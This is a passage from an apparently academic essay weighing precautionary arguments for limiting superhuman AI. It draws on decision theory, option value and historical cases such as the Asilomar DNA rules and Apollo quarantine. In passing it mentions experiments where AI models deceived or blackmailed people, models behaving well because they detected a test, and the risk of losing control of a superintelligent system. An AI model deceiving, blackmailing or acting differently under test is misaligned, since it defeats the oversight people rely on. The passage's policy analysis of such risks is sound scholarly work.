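The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to avoid the dilemma in 2006 by limiting the principle to a few clear cases. Sunstein's later article, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Gardiner's example. If you choose option A, you will either receive $100 or be shot. If you choose option B, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. You have no idea how likely any of these outcomes is. Under the maximin rule, you choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which is B.

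Maximin is a poor rule for everyday life. If you knew that A had only a one in ten million chance of getting you shot, you might reasonably take the $100. Gardiner therefore borrowed three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The worst outcome of the risky option is unacceptable.
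- The people choosing care little about what they could gain by taking the risk.

Gardiner added that the threat has to be realistic.

Suppose governments are considering a worldwide ban on building AI that surpasses people at everything. Today's systems would stay legal. Both sides can accept that the probabilities are unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor insist that they are, which is a problem for their position because unreliable probabilities are one of the conditions for strong precaution. Nearly everyone also finds human extinction unacceptable.

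Supporters and opponents disagree about how much people would give up under a ban on superhuman AI. Opponents expect such AI to cure diseases and make everyone richer, and a person with an incurable illness will hardly agree that these gains matter little. Supporters answer that today's AI already provides a great deal, and that a ban which ends once people know how to control such a system would only postpone the rest. Gardiner argued similarly about climate change. He thought the cost of cutting emissions was large but manageable, and small compared with the harm the cuts might prevent. Sunstein disagreed, because more expensive energy would push many people into poverty. He also thinks that eliminating the worst-case risks of AI would mean giving up extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He is surely right about a permanent ban on all advanced AI, but a short delay to one kind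 of system comes much closer to meeting Gardiner's condition that the gains given up matter little.

Steel reads Gardiner's principle as also requiring that the precaution be certain to prevent the catastrophe. Choosing B meets this condition, since the worst that can happen is a slap on the wrist. But a ban on superhuman AI might fail because somebody builds it in secret, so extinction remains a possible outcome. Maximin alone then gives no reason to choose the ban, even if the ban would make extinction far less likely. A supporter has to argue that the ban lowers the probability of disaster, although maximin was meant for cases where probabilities are unavailable.

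Critics also say that Gardiner avoids contradiction only by making his principle trivial. Of course people should pay a dollar to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe. Steel adds that several rules that usually conflict agree about such easy cases, so these cases don't show which rule to follow when the cost rises. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, goes further and argues that precautionary practices, such as those in navigation, are too varied for any single formula.

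Even a trivial precautionary principle is enough to refute the experiment-first argument. Premise 4 covers every hypothetical technology and every safety measure, so one case that meets Gardiner's conditions refutes it. Mirror bacteria come close to meeting those conditions, because we would give up so little by avoiding them. The limit on AI is a harder case, and the objection that the principle is trivial does matter there.

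For harder cases, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst outcome is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. People can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. But he warns against doing this for every frightening possibility, because a society that spent heavily on a thousand uncertain catastrophes might have nothing left for harms that are 90 percent likely. He also observes that two examples from the earlier literature, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date, though careful philosophers then thought both were good cases for maximin.

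### Steel's test of consistency

Steel keeps the precautionary principle general and has people apply it by specifying how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what precaution follows. Two conditions then make sure that the precaution is proportionate. Consistency requires that the same version of the principle doesn't also recommend against the precaution. Efficiency requires people to prefer the less costly of the precautions that meet the consistency condition.

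One version of the precautionary principle would ban any activity that could conceivably cause human extinction, including the development of superhuman AI. But the ban could also conceivably cause extinction, for example by starting a nuclear war over its enforcement or by leaving people without the AI that would have stopped a pandemic. This version therefore fails because it forbids the ban it requires.

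If the evidence must include a detailed account of how the harm would happen, with some observations to support it, supporters of the ban can offer the argument that AI with lasting goals would seek power, together with the experiments in which models deceived or blackmailed people. They can then ask opponents for an equally good case that the ban would kill everyone. The pandemic story probably falls short, because people have other defences against disease. The fear of a reckless rival is more serious, because a ban that stopped only careful developers could make loss of control more likely. The evidence about AI that supports the ban would then count against it.

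Supporters and opponents of the ban are therefore arguing largely about enforcement: whether inspectors can find large data centres, and whether rival governments would keep an agreement. People can study both questions without a working superintelligence. Premise 2 is about the design of the machine, so even if it is true, people can still find out whether a ban would pass Steel's test.

It is harder for supporters of a ban to show that it is efficient. The comparison has to be between measures that do roughly the same good, because otherwise the cheapest precaution, such as a leaflet, would be preferred to any law. Opponents say that tests and supervision would protect people almost as well as a ban, at far less cost. Supporters reply that tests miss rare failures, and that a model may behave well because it has detected the test.

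Steel also intends precautions to be proportionate to the threat's plausibility and severity. Weak evidence can then justify a modest response, such as more research, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* lists among the precautions that can fill the third blank. Uuk and colleagues similarly think that weak evidence of a catastrophic risk such as loss of control justifies steady investment in better tests rather than dismissal or short-term alarm. Because the evidence about loss of control may stay weak even if the danger is real, they also advise regulators not to demand the same standard of evidence for every kind of risk.

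### Which possibilities deserve weight?

All these repairs depend on separating realistic threats from fantasies. Hopster, who has written on precaution and climate policy, finds that scholars in this debate agree that precaution is warranted only when harm is a realistic possibility, though they agree on little else. They have had more trouble saying what makes a possibility realistic.

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), written during the debate over nanotechnology, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson examines what he calls mere possibility arguments. The negative form is that we should not do something because it could have a bad result, and the positive form is that we should do it because it could have a good one. Anyone can produce an unlimited number of these arguments. For example, almost any action could start a social conflict that ends in war, and so could failing to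 act.

Some mere possibility arguments are still good ones. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly made pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he should put it down. The warning is persuasive because he would gain almost nothing by pulling the trigger, which meets Gardiner's condition about gains. A similar warning is less persuasive against tiny devices that carry drugs to diseased organs. They might prove poisonous after many years, but they might also cure people whom existing treatments cannot help.

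Hansson proposes two tests, one of which is the test of alternative effects. In this test, you look for an opposite effect of the same action that is at least as plausible and at least as important as the feared one. For example, one person might warn that brain implants could let governments control people's behaviour, and another might point out that they could let paralysed people move. If neither effect is more plausible or more important than the other, the warning alone gives no reason to stop.

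The test of alternative causes is to ask whether the harm would be just as plausible without the technology. Critics said that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor. Hansson replies that nearly any useful technology could do this, including whatever people would fund instead. He applies the same test to promised benefits. Enthusiasts said that nanotechnology would provide cheap fresh water from the sea, but unless someone outlines how it would do so, biotechnology might be just as likely to provide it.

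A case against advanced AI based only on the possibility that it could destroy humanity would fail the test of alternative effects, since AI could also conceivably save humanity from something else. Supporters of a limit have to show that the disaster is more plausible than the rescue. The argument about power-seeking and experiments on today's models give them evidence that, though weak, goes beyond mere possibility. Likewise, opponents who say that a limit would prevent a cure for every disease have to explain how superhuman AI would find the cures and why today's AI can't.

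The test of alternative causes gives different results for different limits. An effective worldwide ban on building superhuman AI would remove the danger of losing control of it. If only one company pauses and its competitors would build the same system a few months later, the disaster is about as plausible with the pause as without it. The company then needs another reason to pause, such as using the time to make its own system safer or to persuade the others.

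Hansson calls these tests a first beginning, and possibilities that survive them still need closer study. In earlier work he listed some signs that an uncertain danger is serious: it is novel, it has no limits in space or time, or it interferes with a complex system in balance. Superhuman AI would probably show all three. These signs are reasons to look more carefully, but the early internet arguably showed them too and did not cause a catastrophe.

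### Pascal's wager

Opponents of precaution sometimes say that it repeats the mistake in Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that you should live as a believer even if you doubt that God exists, because the possible reward is infinite. The expected reward is then also infinite, however small the chance that God exists. Similarly, it seems that anyone could justify any restriction on AI by multiplying a tiny probability of extinction by an enormous loss.

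The standard objection to the wager is an instance of Hansson's test of alternative effects. There might be a god who rewards honest doubters and punishes people who believe for the sake of a reward. The calculation then becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. With a very large but finite value *V*, the result is (*p* − *q*)*V*, where *p* is the probability of the intended effect and *q* is the probability of the opposite effect. Whether the result is positive depends on whether *p* is larger than *q*, however large *V* is. If the chance that a limit on AI prevents extinction is one in a trillion, nobody can be confident that it is larger than the chance that the limit causes extinction.

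The reply to the comparison with Pascal's wager is that most advocates of AI safety measures claim a substantial risk. The law professor Matthew Tokson makes this case in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), which answers Narayanan and Kapoor. He cites a survey in which, by his account, a majority of AI experts gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or something equivalent. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were far less worried, but they still put the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 at about 1 in 260, and people buy insurance against less likely events.

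This is a good answer to the charge that the probability is minute, but it doesn't answer the charge that the probability has no basis. A made-up 10 percent chance is no better than a made-up chance of one in a billion. Tokson answers that experts reason from things they have observed: narrow AI that already outperforms people, systems that found unwanted ways to reach their goals, and species that died out after more capable ones arrived. These observations make the danger more than a fantasy, but they don't show whether the right number is 10 percent or a tenth of a percent.

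Tokson says that nobody can measure the risk precisely and recommends maximin, which ignores probabilities. This is in some tension with his reliance on experts who call the risk substantial. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. One is ambiguity aversion, which means deciding as if the probabilities were unfavourable when you cannot give sharp ones. The other is risk avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes extra weight even when you know how likely they are. Someone who accepts a rough figure of several percent can rely on risk avoidance, or simply on expected value, and doesn't need maximin. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik rejects one-sided burdens of proof because they lead to extreme conclusions, but finds that ordinary expected values already justify great caution about novel technologies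 that could transform the world.

### Surprises that nobody has listed

A new technology may also cause harm that nobody has thought of, as chlorofluorocarbons did when they damaged the ozone layer. Ordinary decision theory can't account for such harms because it begins with a list of the ways the world might be, called the state space, and assumes that the truth is on the list.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, end the list of possible states with a "none of the above" entry, the residual state *r*. Each state *s* gets a number μ(*s*) between 0 and 1, its degree of membership, which expresses how fully the decision maker accepts it as a possibility. These numbers are not probabilities and need not add up to 1. Nobody knows how well each option would turn out in the residual state, but the decision maker may be able to put bounds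 on how much their outcomes would differ.

Suppose that a novel option looks better than a safe one on the known list. Let *D* be its total advantage there, with the advantage in each state multiplied by that state's degree of membership. In the residual state, the safe option does better by at least *L* and at most *U*, where a negative number means that it does worse. If we add up the weighted results for all states, there are three possibilities:

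- If μ(*r*) × *L* is greater than *D*, choose the safe option.
- If μ(*r*) × *U* is less than *D*, choose the novel option.
- If *D* lies between the two, the rule gives no verdict.

Dominitz and Manski also consider a rule based on regret, which is how far an option falls short of the best one in a given state. Under this rule, you multiply each regret by the state's degree of membership, then choose the option whose largest result is smallest.

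The table applies both rules to an invented case. The novel option has a known advantage of *D* = 10, and the residual state's degree of membership is 0.1. On the known list, the largest weighted regret is 10 for the novel option and 20 for the safe one.

| In the residual state, the safe option does better by | Adding up | Smallest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 200 to 1,000 | Safe option | Safe option |
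| 0 to 1,000 | No verdict | Safe option |
| −1,000 to 1,000 | No verdict | Tie |
| −1,000 to 200 | No verdict | Novel option |

If surprises could be equally good or bad, neither the regret rule nor the adding-up rule supports precaution. If surprises can only be bad, the regret rule favours the safe option because the rule depends on the worst possible surprise. The adding-up rule favours the safe option only if even the mildest surprise is bad enough to outweigh the other option's known advantage.

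Dominitz and Manski take their example of precaution from a 2013 paper by Simon Grant and John Quiggin. Grant and Quiggin compare an option whose consequences people understand well with one that depends heavily on unknowns. If "most surprises are unpleasant", they argue, an analysis that counts only the known risks will underestimate the harm from the second option. But the size of the surprises matters as well as how many are unpleasant. If nine surprises in ten each do 100 units of harm and the tenth brings 1,000 units of benefit, the average surprise is a benefit of 10 units.

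One reason to expect surprises to be bad on balance is that random changes to a complicated working system, such as a living body, are more likely to damage it than to improve it. This is probably why Hansson's signs of danger include interference with complex systems in balance. But engineers don't make changes at random, and they can drop the ones that turn out badly if the damage is limited.

Another reason is that companies have a strong incentive to find every benefit of a product and a much weaker one to find its harms. If more of the benefits than the harms are already known, the undiscovered effects will tend to be harms. This seems plausible for chemicals and medicines, but it is less clear for AI because many people now work full time to find its dangers.

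History is only a limited guide to whether surprises tend to be harmful. The European Environment Agency's "Late lessons from early warnings" describes many unpleasant surprises, but its cases were chosen because governments had handled the hazards too slowly. A collection of happy accidents in medicine would give the opposite impression. AI has often surprised forecasters, sometimes pleasantly, as with the solution of a famous mathematical problem, and sometimes unpleasantly, as when tests of its hacking abilities led to real intrusions.

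There is a more specific reason for superhuman AI. A system that is good at pursuing a goal will find methods that its developers did not think of. Many of these will be welcome if the system shares its developers' goals, but if it doesn't, it has no reason to avoid methods that harm them, and a more capable system can find more such methods. This would justify expecting mostly bad surprises from a system with the wrong goals, but the two sides already disagree about how likely developers are to build one.

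Opponents of a limit can use the same mathematics, because a worldwide ban on a kind of AI would also be new and might have consequences that nobody has listed. *L* and *U* measure the difference between the two options, so they must include surprises from the ban. Supporters can fairly reply that governments could end a temporary, easily lifted ban if it went wrong, whereas nobody could undo the loss of control over a superintelligent AI. That reply is much weaker for a permanent ban, or one that needs a powerful new agency to enforce it.

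## Weighing a missing safety rule against a useless one

A mistaken ban does less harm if governments can lift it than if it is permanent, but it still does some harm and may do no good. The opposite mistake is to have no rule when the danger is real. According to premise 4 of the experiment-first argument, safety rules adopted without experimental knowledge always do more harm than good. A short calculation shows what would have to be true for this premise to hold.

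### When is it better to wait?

Suppose that a danger is real with probability *p* and, if real, would cause a loss *L*. A rule against it costs *C*. Nobody knows yet what safety requires, so whoever writes the rule has to guess, and the guess is right with probability *e*. The rule prevents the whole loss if the guess is right and is useless otherwise.

A government that acts now pays *C* whatever happens. Compared with never doing anything, acting now is worth

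*peL* − *C*.

A government that waits adopts the rule only after a warning. If the danger is real, a warning comes in time with probability *s*, so waiting is worth

*ps*(*eL* − *C*).

Most feared dangers are not real, and a government that waits saves the money it would have spent on rules against them. But a warning about a real danger may come too late.

Let *p* = 1 percent, *L* = 1,000,000, *C* = 1,000, *e* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.5. Acting now is worth 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000, and waiting is worth 0.005 × 199,000 = 995. These values are nearly equal, so a small change in any one of the five numbers can make waiting the better choice.

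| Assumption | Acting now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,000 | 995 |
| The guess is right less often (*e* = 0.1) | 0 | 495 |
| The guess is hardly ever right (*e* = 0.05) | −500 | 245 |
| A timely warning is unlikely (*s* = 0.1) | 1,000 | 199 |

With these numbers, premise 4 is true only if *e* is below *C*/(*pL*), which is 0.1. At *e* = 0.2 the early rule prevents twice as much loss as it costs. A supporter of the experiment-first argument could retreat to the weaker claim that waiting is better still. In general, acting now is better if

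*peL*(1 − *s*) > *C*(1 − *ps*).

The left side is the loss that an early rule would prevent but a late one would not. The right side is what a government can expect to save by waiting.

Premise 2 gives some reason to think *e* is low, since people who know nothing about a design will often guess wrong about how to make it safe. But waiting also requires a high *s*, and the experiment-first argument gives no reason to expect one. As *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out, regulators often cannot know in advance what an industry will learn, how quickly, or whether it can learn at all. If the first clear sign of a danger is the catastrophe itself, *s* is zero. Governments also have to act on the warning, which they were slow to do with tobacco and fossil fuels.

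The calculation leaves out false alarms. If an alarm went off in one of every ten cases where the danger was not real, a government that waited would spend 99 more on average, and waiting would be worth 896.

It also leaves out learning, which matters more. After a warning, people usually know more about what went wrong, so a rule they write then is more likely to be right. If *e* rises to 0.4 after a warning, waiting is worth 1,995, about twice as much as acting now.

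However, a government that acts early can learn too. Suppose its first rule turns out to be wrong, a warning still comes half the time, and it then pays for a second rule with the same 0.4 chance of being right. Acting early is then worth 1,000 + 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 399,000, or 2,596, which is better than waiting. But if the early rule stops the experiments that would have produced warnings, and the chance of a timely warning falls from 50 percent to below about 31 percent, waiting is better again.

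### The value of keeping options open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied a similar problem about land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it with two periods. Someone can develop a piece of land in either period but cannot undo the development. By the second period, they will know more about the land's value.

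Suppose a dam would bring benefits of 20 in the first period and 100 in the second. Left alone, the valley brings nothing in the first period and either nothing or 180 in the second, with equal probability. A planner who compares averages for the second period finds 100 for the dam and 90 for the valley, and builds at once for a total of 120. Waiting would let the planner build the dam if the valley proves worthless and keep the valley if it proves valuable. The average result would then be (100 + 180)/2 = 140, so waiting is better even though it gives up the 20 from the first period.

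The option value is 40, the difference between deciding later with knowledge (140) and deciding now, using averages, what to do in the second period (100). It does not depend on a dislike of risk. In this model it is never negative, because a planner who learns nothing useful can still do what looked best before.

Option value is a reason to be cautious about any technology that people cannot take back. But failing to act can also be irreversible. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, give the example of a polluted lake. If a government controls the pollution and later learns that the lake was in no danger, it can let the pollution resume. But if it does nothing and the trout die out, another species may take their place, and the trout may not return even after the water is clean.

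The same reasoning can count against a rule. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that power companies forced to install equipment to clean their smoke cannot get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. Such unrecoverable costs are a reason to wait, even though the risk of lasting damage is a reason to act early.

In Pindyck's simplest model, the damage done by each unit of pollution drifts up and down at random. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a permanent cut in emissions once the expected damage equals the cost. Because the cost is unrecoverable, the government should wait until the damage is γ/(γ − 1) times that level. If the damage has no upward or downward trend,

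γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2*r*/σ²),

where *r* is the discount rate and σ measures how much the damage fluctuates. With *r* = 4 percent and σ = 20 percent a year, γ is 2, so the damage has to reach twice the ordinary threshold before the policy is worth adopting.

That is a strong argument for patience about problems like smog, which people can watch getting worse. It is much weaker for a sudden catastrophe, because Pindyck assumes the government always knows the current level of damage and can act as soon as it crosses a threshold. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) draws a similar distinction for climate policy, where waiting can be best if people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action.

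People learn about AI partly by using it and partly as time passes, for example while researchers study existing systems. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. Using a technology more widely may spread irreversible harm, while waiting delays its benefits. They prove that a regulator gets the best worst-case results by capping how far a company may scale up the technology in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The cap works even if the company knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others. If the company scales up more slowly than the cap allows, it does so to keep the option of stopping, which also benefits everyone else. But to choose the cap, the regulator still needs a starting probability that the technology is harmful, and that probability is what people disagree about.

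Extra time also helps little if nobody uses it well. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times to keep the most advanced model under a fixed monthly risk of catastrophe. Each halving would take 2.9 months even if the company put all its computing power into safety, so the research alone would take about 17 months. To stay ahead of a rival, the company would have to finish the model within 30 months. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could meet both the risk limit and the deadline. Nobody has measured how productive it is, so a government that orders a delay cannot know how much the delay will reduce the risk.

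### What a useless rule costs

The burden of obeying a rule is only part of *C*. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, the British software engineer Anthony Finkelstein, writing as prof serious (2026), objects to rules based on conjecture about what AI might do. As a chartered engineer, he does accept codes and laws that prevent failures for which there is a credible technical basis.

His most interesting objection is that uncertainty about a technology leads governments to restrict it, the restrictions stop the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty, and the remaining uncertainty then seems to justify the restrictions. In the model above, such a restriction is the early rule that makes a timely warning less likely, which can be enough to make waiting the better choice.

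How serious the circularity is depends on what the rule forbids. Biologists can study mirror molecules while a ban on whole mirror bacteria is in force, but a ban on all research into AI agents would end most of the tests that could show whether agents are dangerous. Uncertainty can also persist without any rules. A company that finds a fault in its own model may have good commercial reasons to keep quiet about it. In that case, a duty to report faults would reduce the uncertainty.

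Finkelstein also worries about lock-in. Engineers design a young technology around the rules of the time, and those design choices can outlast the rules, because repealing a law may be much easier than redesigning everything built to comply with it. Lock-in is an unrecoverable cost in Pindyck's sense, and a reason to prefer early rules that don't affect the design.

Rules can also protect established companies. A large company can afford lawyers and test teams that a new competitor cannot. Finkelstein wonders whether exaggerated worries about AI, and a readiness to accept limits on it, might help the companies that already lead the market. A government can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, but then the rules would not cover a dangerous system built by one of them.

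The last drawback is false comfort. A government that has passed an ambitious law may feel it has dealt with the problem and pay less attention to ordinary harms already happening. Finkelstein would rather have an observatory that watches for harm and can call for quick action. That is a good plan for harms that start small, but in the model's terms it is a bet that *s* is high.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

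In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor, Aaron Wildavsky (1979) defended his view that avoiding all risk is the most dangerous policy. He argued that people learn only by making mistakes. First models are rarely reliable, and engineers improve the second generation by finding out what was wrong with the first. If nobody may try anything without a guarantee against error, there will be no first generation to learn from. He thought the steam engine would never have met that requirement.

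Wildavsky also thought that strict prevention could make a disaster worse. Ruling out one imaginable harm after another is expensive, so small firms drop out and a few large organisations remain. These tend to work in the same way, and if they have all overlooked the same danger, they will fail together. For this reason he wanted a country to use many sources of energy, and said he would limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate.

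*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) explains the general principle in Wildavsky's later work, which Wildavsky called the rule of sacrifice. Under this rule, a system stays safe as a whole because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. For example, a market survives the bankruptcy of a badly run company, and the other companies learn from it.

Short thinks Wildavsky gives too much credit to trial and error. Scientists discovered many hazards through basic research and public health monitoring, which governments funded to prevent harm. Also, the people who suffer from an error are often not the ones who profit from the trial.

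For AI, the best reply is that the rule of sacrifice fails if one part can destroy the whole. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) examine how the United States regulated five dangerous technologies. They say trial and error works badly when an error could affect the whole planet, be impossible to reverse, or go unnoticed for decades. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate. Even so, they found that trial and error had worked better for pesticides than they expected. Beekeepers saw their bees dying soon after farmers began spraying in the 1870s, and by the 1890s experts were advising farmers not to spray until the trees had finished blossoming.

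Wildavsky allowed exceptions to premise 4. According to the abstract of *Searching for Safety*, society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and in his 1979 letter he would still guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils. His argument is a good reason to doubt rules against a long list of minor hazards. But anyone would count loss of control over a superintelligent AI among the most dangerous evils, though people disagree about whether it is likely.

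### Could safety measures make the first failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, three philosophers who take the danger of AI very seriously, raise a stranger objection in *AI Safety* (2024). They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her from eventually falling, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a fatal accident.

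They argue that AI safety may work like the chalk. Safety measures do harm if a serious failure is certain, a more powerful system will do more damage when it fails, and the measures postpone the first failure until the system is more powerful. This argument has some merit, because safeguards that prevent small embarrassments can persuade customers to give an AI access to their bank accounts, where a failure would cost more.

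Suppose that each generation of AI can do ten times as much harm as the one before, and that a safety measure postpones a certain failure by one generation. The expected harm is then ten times greater. The measure would be worthwhile only if it also reduced the chance of failure, or the harm done, by more than 90%.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures could achieve such a reduction. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people. Safety also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the board, while destruction requires no such precision. If developers use AI to improve the safeguards, the danger may grow along with them, and even a brief period in which it exceeds them could be enough for a disaster.

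The best reply is that a safety measure can also keep the climber near the ground. A pause or a limit on an AI's capabilities prevents the higher climb that makes the fall worse. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. They also concede that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because the climber could grab them as she fell. An AI company can similarly limit a system's access so that a later failure does less damage.

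The argument also concentrates on the first failure, but the total harm is what matters. Cappelen and colleagues admit this with the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack fifteen times larger, but you should obviously save it. A small early failure of AI helps only if people respond by stopping or by making later systems safer, and they may not.

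Supporters of the experiment-first argument can't easily use this objection, because it assumes we are certain that AI will fail badly, and premise 2 rules out that kind of knowledge.

### Britain's road locomotives

Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 is the standard example of a foolish early rule. It limited steam-powered road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag to warn people with horses.

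Parliament wrote the law for heavy steam engines, which it knew frightened horses and damaged roads. It did not know that light petrol cars would appear about 20 years later, but the law applied to them too because it defined a locomotive by how it was powered, not by its weight. In 1881 a court held that even a steam tricycle counted. The Hague ban on bombing from balloons was also worded broadly enough to cover aeroplanes, so broad wording can be an advantage or a drawback.

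The act did make people safer, since an engine that moves at walking pace behind a man with a flag will rarely run anyone over. A 4 mph limit would have prevented most of the deaths that cars later caused, but it would also have removed most of the reason to own a car. The immediate cost was three men's wages for every slow journey. People have also blamed the act for Britain's late start in car making, but it was probably only one of several causes, since American manufacturers had no such national law and also lagged behind the French in the early 1890s.

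Finkelstein's circularity fits this case well. Nobody could legally test a fast vehicle on a British road, so Britain had little experience of its own to show that a light car could share the road with horses. Parliament dropped the national requirement for a flag in 1878 but kept the old speed limits for light vehicles until 1896.

### Apollo's quarantine

Before the first Moon landing in 1969, NASA did not know whether the Moon had microbes that could harm life on Earth. Most scientists thought it very unlikely, but NASA still built a quarantine laboratory in Houston and isolated the returning astronauts for about three weeks. It applied these precautions to Apollo 11, 12 and 14 (Pugel, 2017). The quarantine cost millions of dollars, a tiny part of the programme's total of about $25 billion.

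The Apollo 11 quarantine was a reasonable precaution against a remote but enormous danger, but it probably would not have worked. Scoles, in *Cosmic luck*, reports a study by the historian Dagomar Degroot, who concluded that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed". According to IFLScience's *After returning from the moon the Apollo 11 crew quarantined*, the capsule vented its air on the way down, and the crew opened the hatch in the Pacific. Any microbes that could live in seawater would have escaped before the quarantine began. NASA had considered lifting the sealed capsule onto the ship with the men inside, but judged this too dangerous for them.

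The laboratory also had breaches. The National Academies' *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) explains that many of the laboratory's scientists were sure the Moon was sterile and disliked the inconvenience of the precautions. They also knew about the gap in containment at splashdown, which made strict discipline in Houston seem pointless.

NASA had identified the correct requirement, to let nothing out, but failed to meet it. The *e* in the model therefore has to include the chance that people will follow the rule when it is inconvenient and they don't believe in the danger. A rule that nobody follows is useless however large *L* is, and it can give false comfort. But the mistake was easy to end. According to Scientific American, later crews did not have to quarantine on their return because by then it was clear that the Moon was lifeless.

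### The Asilomar rules on recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacterium infected a laboratory worker and spread. Nobody knew, and Berg cancelled the experiment. In 1974 a committee of scientists asked other researchers to hold off on the riskiest experiments of this kind, and in February 1975 participants at an international conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines.

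The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued detailed rules in 1976. According to Morone and Woodhouse, the NIH banned six types of experiment and allowed the rest, with stricter conditions for those that might be more dangerous. Scientists had to do the more dangerous work in laboratories sealed with air locks, using bacteria so weak that they would probably die if they escaped.

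Researchers then tested the fears one by one. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion bacteria of the usual laboratory strain, and all the bacteria died within days. Over two years, researchers found none of the strain in the stools of 64 people who worked with it. Another team tried to create a dangerous organism by putting the DNA of a virus into the bacteria, then gave the bacteria to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations caused illness, and much less often than the virus alone did.

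These results left some doubts. People taking antibiotics can carry strains that would otherwise die, and critics said the one harmful combination had revealed a new route of infection. Still, the results reassured most experts. The NIH relaxed its rules in several steps from 1978, and by spring 1982 it no longer banned any type of experiment outright.

The main burdens were special laboratories and a delay of up to eight years for the riskiest experiments. The danger seems to have been much smaller than people feared, so the rules may have prevented no harm. If the danger had been real, the weakened bacteria would probably have limited the damage, though Morone and Woodhouse doubt that the NIH could enforce all its rules on laboratory practice.

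Asilomar is the best historical answer to Finkelstein's circularity, because the restrictions allowed the experiments that later justified lifting them. It is also an unusually favourable case, because scientists could test the worst outcome on mice in a closed room, which is impossible for a large nuclear accident. Critics also objected that scientists had an interest in finding the research safe, and that the NIH funded the work it was regulating.

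### Thresholds on AI training compute

Recent AI rules often apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, or compute. An American executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The model's developer must then test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

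Legislators did not know which abilities would make a model dangerous, or how much compute those abilities would require. They chose compute because it is easier to measure than danger. Gan cites research finding that regulators can detect and monitor compute. The rules cost money for tests and paperwork, but a training run at the European threshold already cost tens of millions of dollars when the EU adopted the act, so the rules affected few small companies.

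A training-compute threshold is a poor guide to danger, however. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the European threshold. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers, without adding to its training compute. Over time, ordinary models also exceed any fixed threshold. Gan reports that training compute has doubled every six months since the early 2010s. If this continues, it will increase tenfold in about 20 months.

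Governments can correct such a threshold easily. The European Commission can change the number or classify a model below it as a systemic risk, and in the United States a new president revoked the executive order after 15 months. No AI has yet caused the kind of catastrophe these rules address, so nobody knows whether they would prevent one. A developer could comply fully with the European act and still build a model that escapes its control. The rules are more likely to help by raising *s*, since a developer that has to test its model and report serious incidents may find a danger while there is still time to respond.

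## Safety measures that do not depend on knowing the design

Legislators were able to tie their rules to training compute without knowing how a dangerous model would work. Premise 1 of the experiment-first argument is about conditions that a design has to meet, but a government can also collect information, commit itself to act on a certain test result, make developers argue that a system is safe, or slow development down. None of these measures requires knowing the design of the future system. They do require other knowledge, and premise 2 may be true of that knowledge.

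### Rules for collecting evidence

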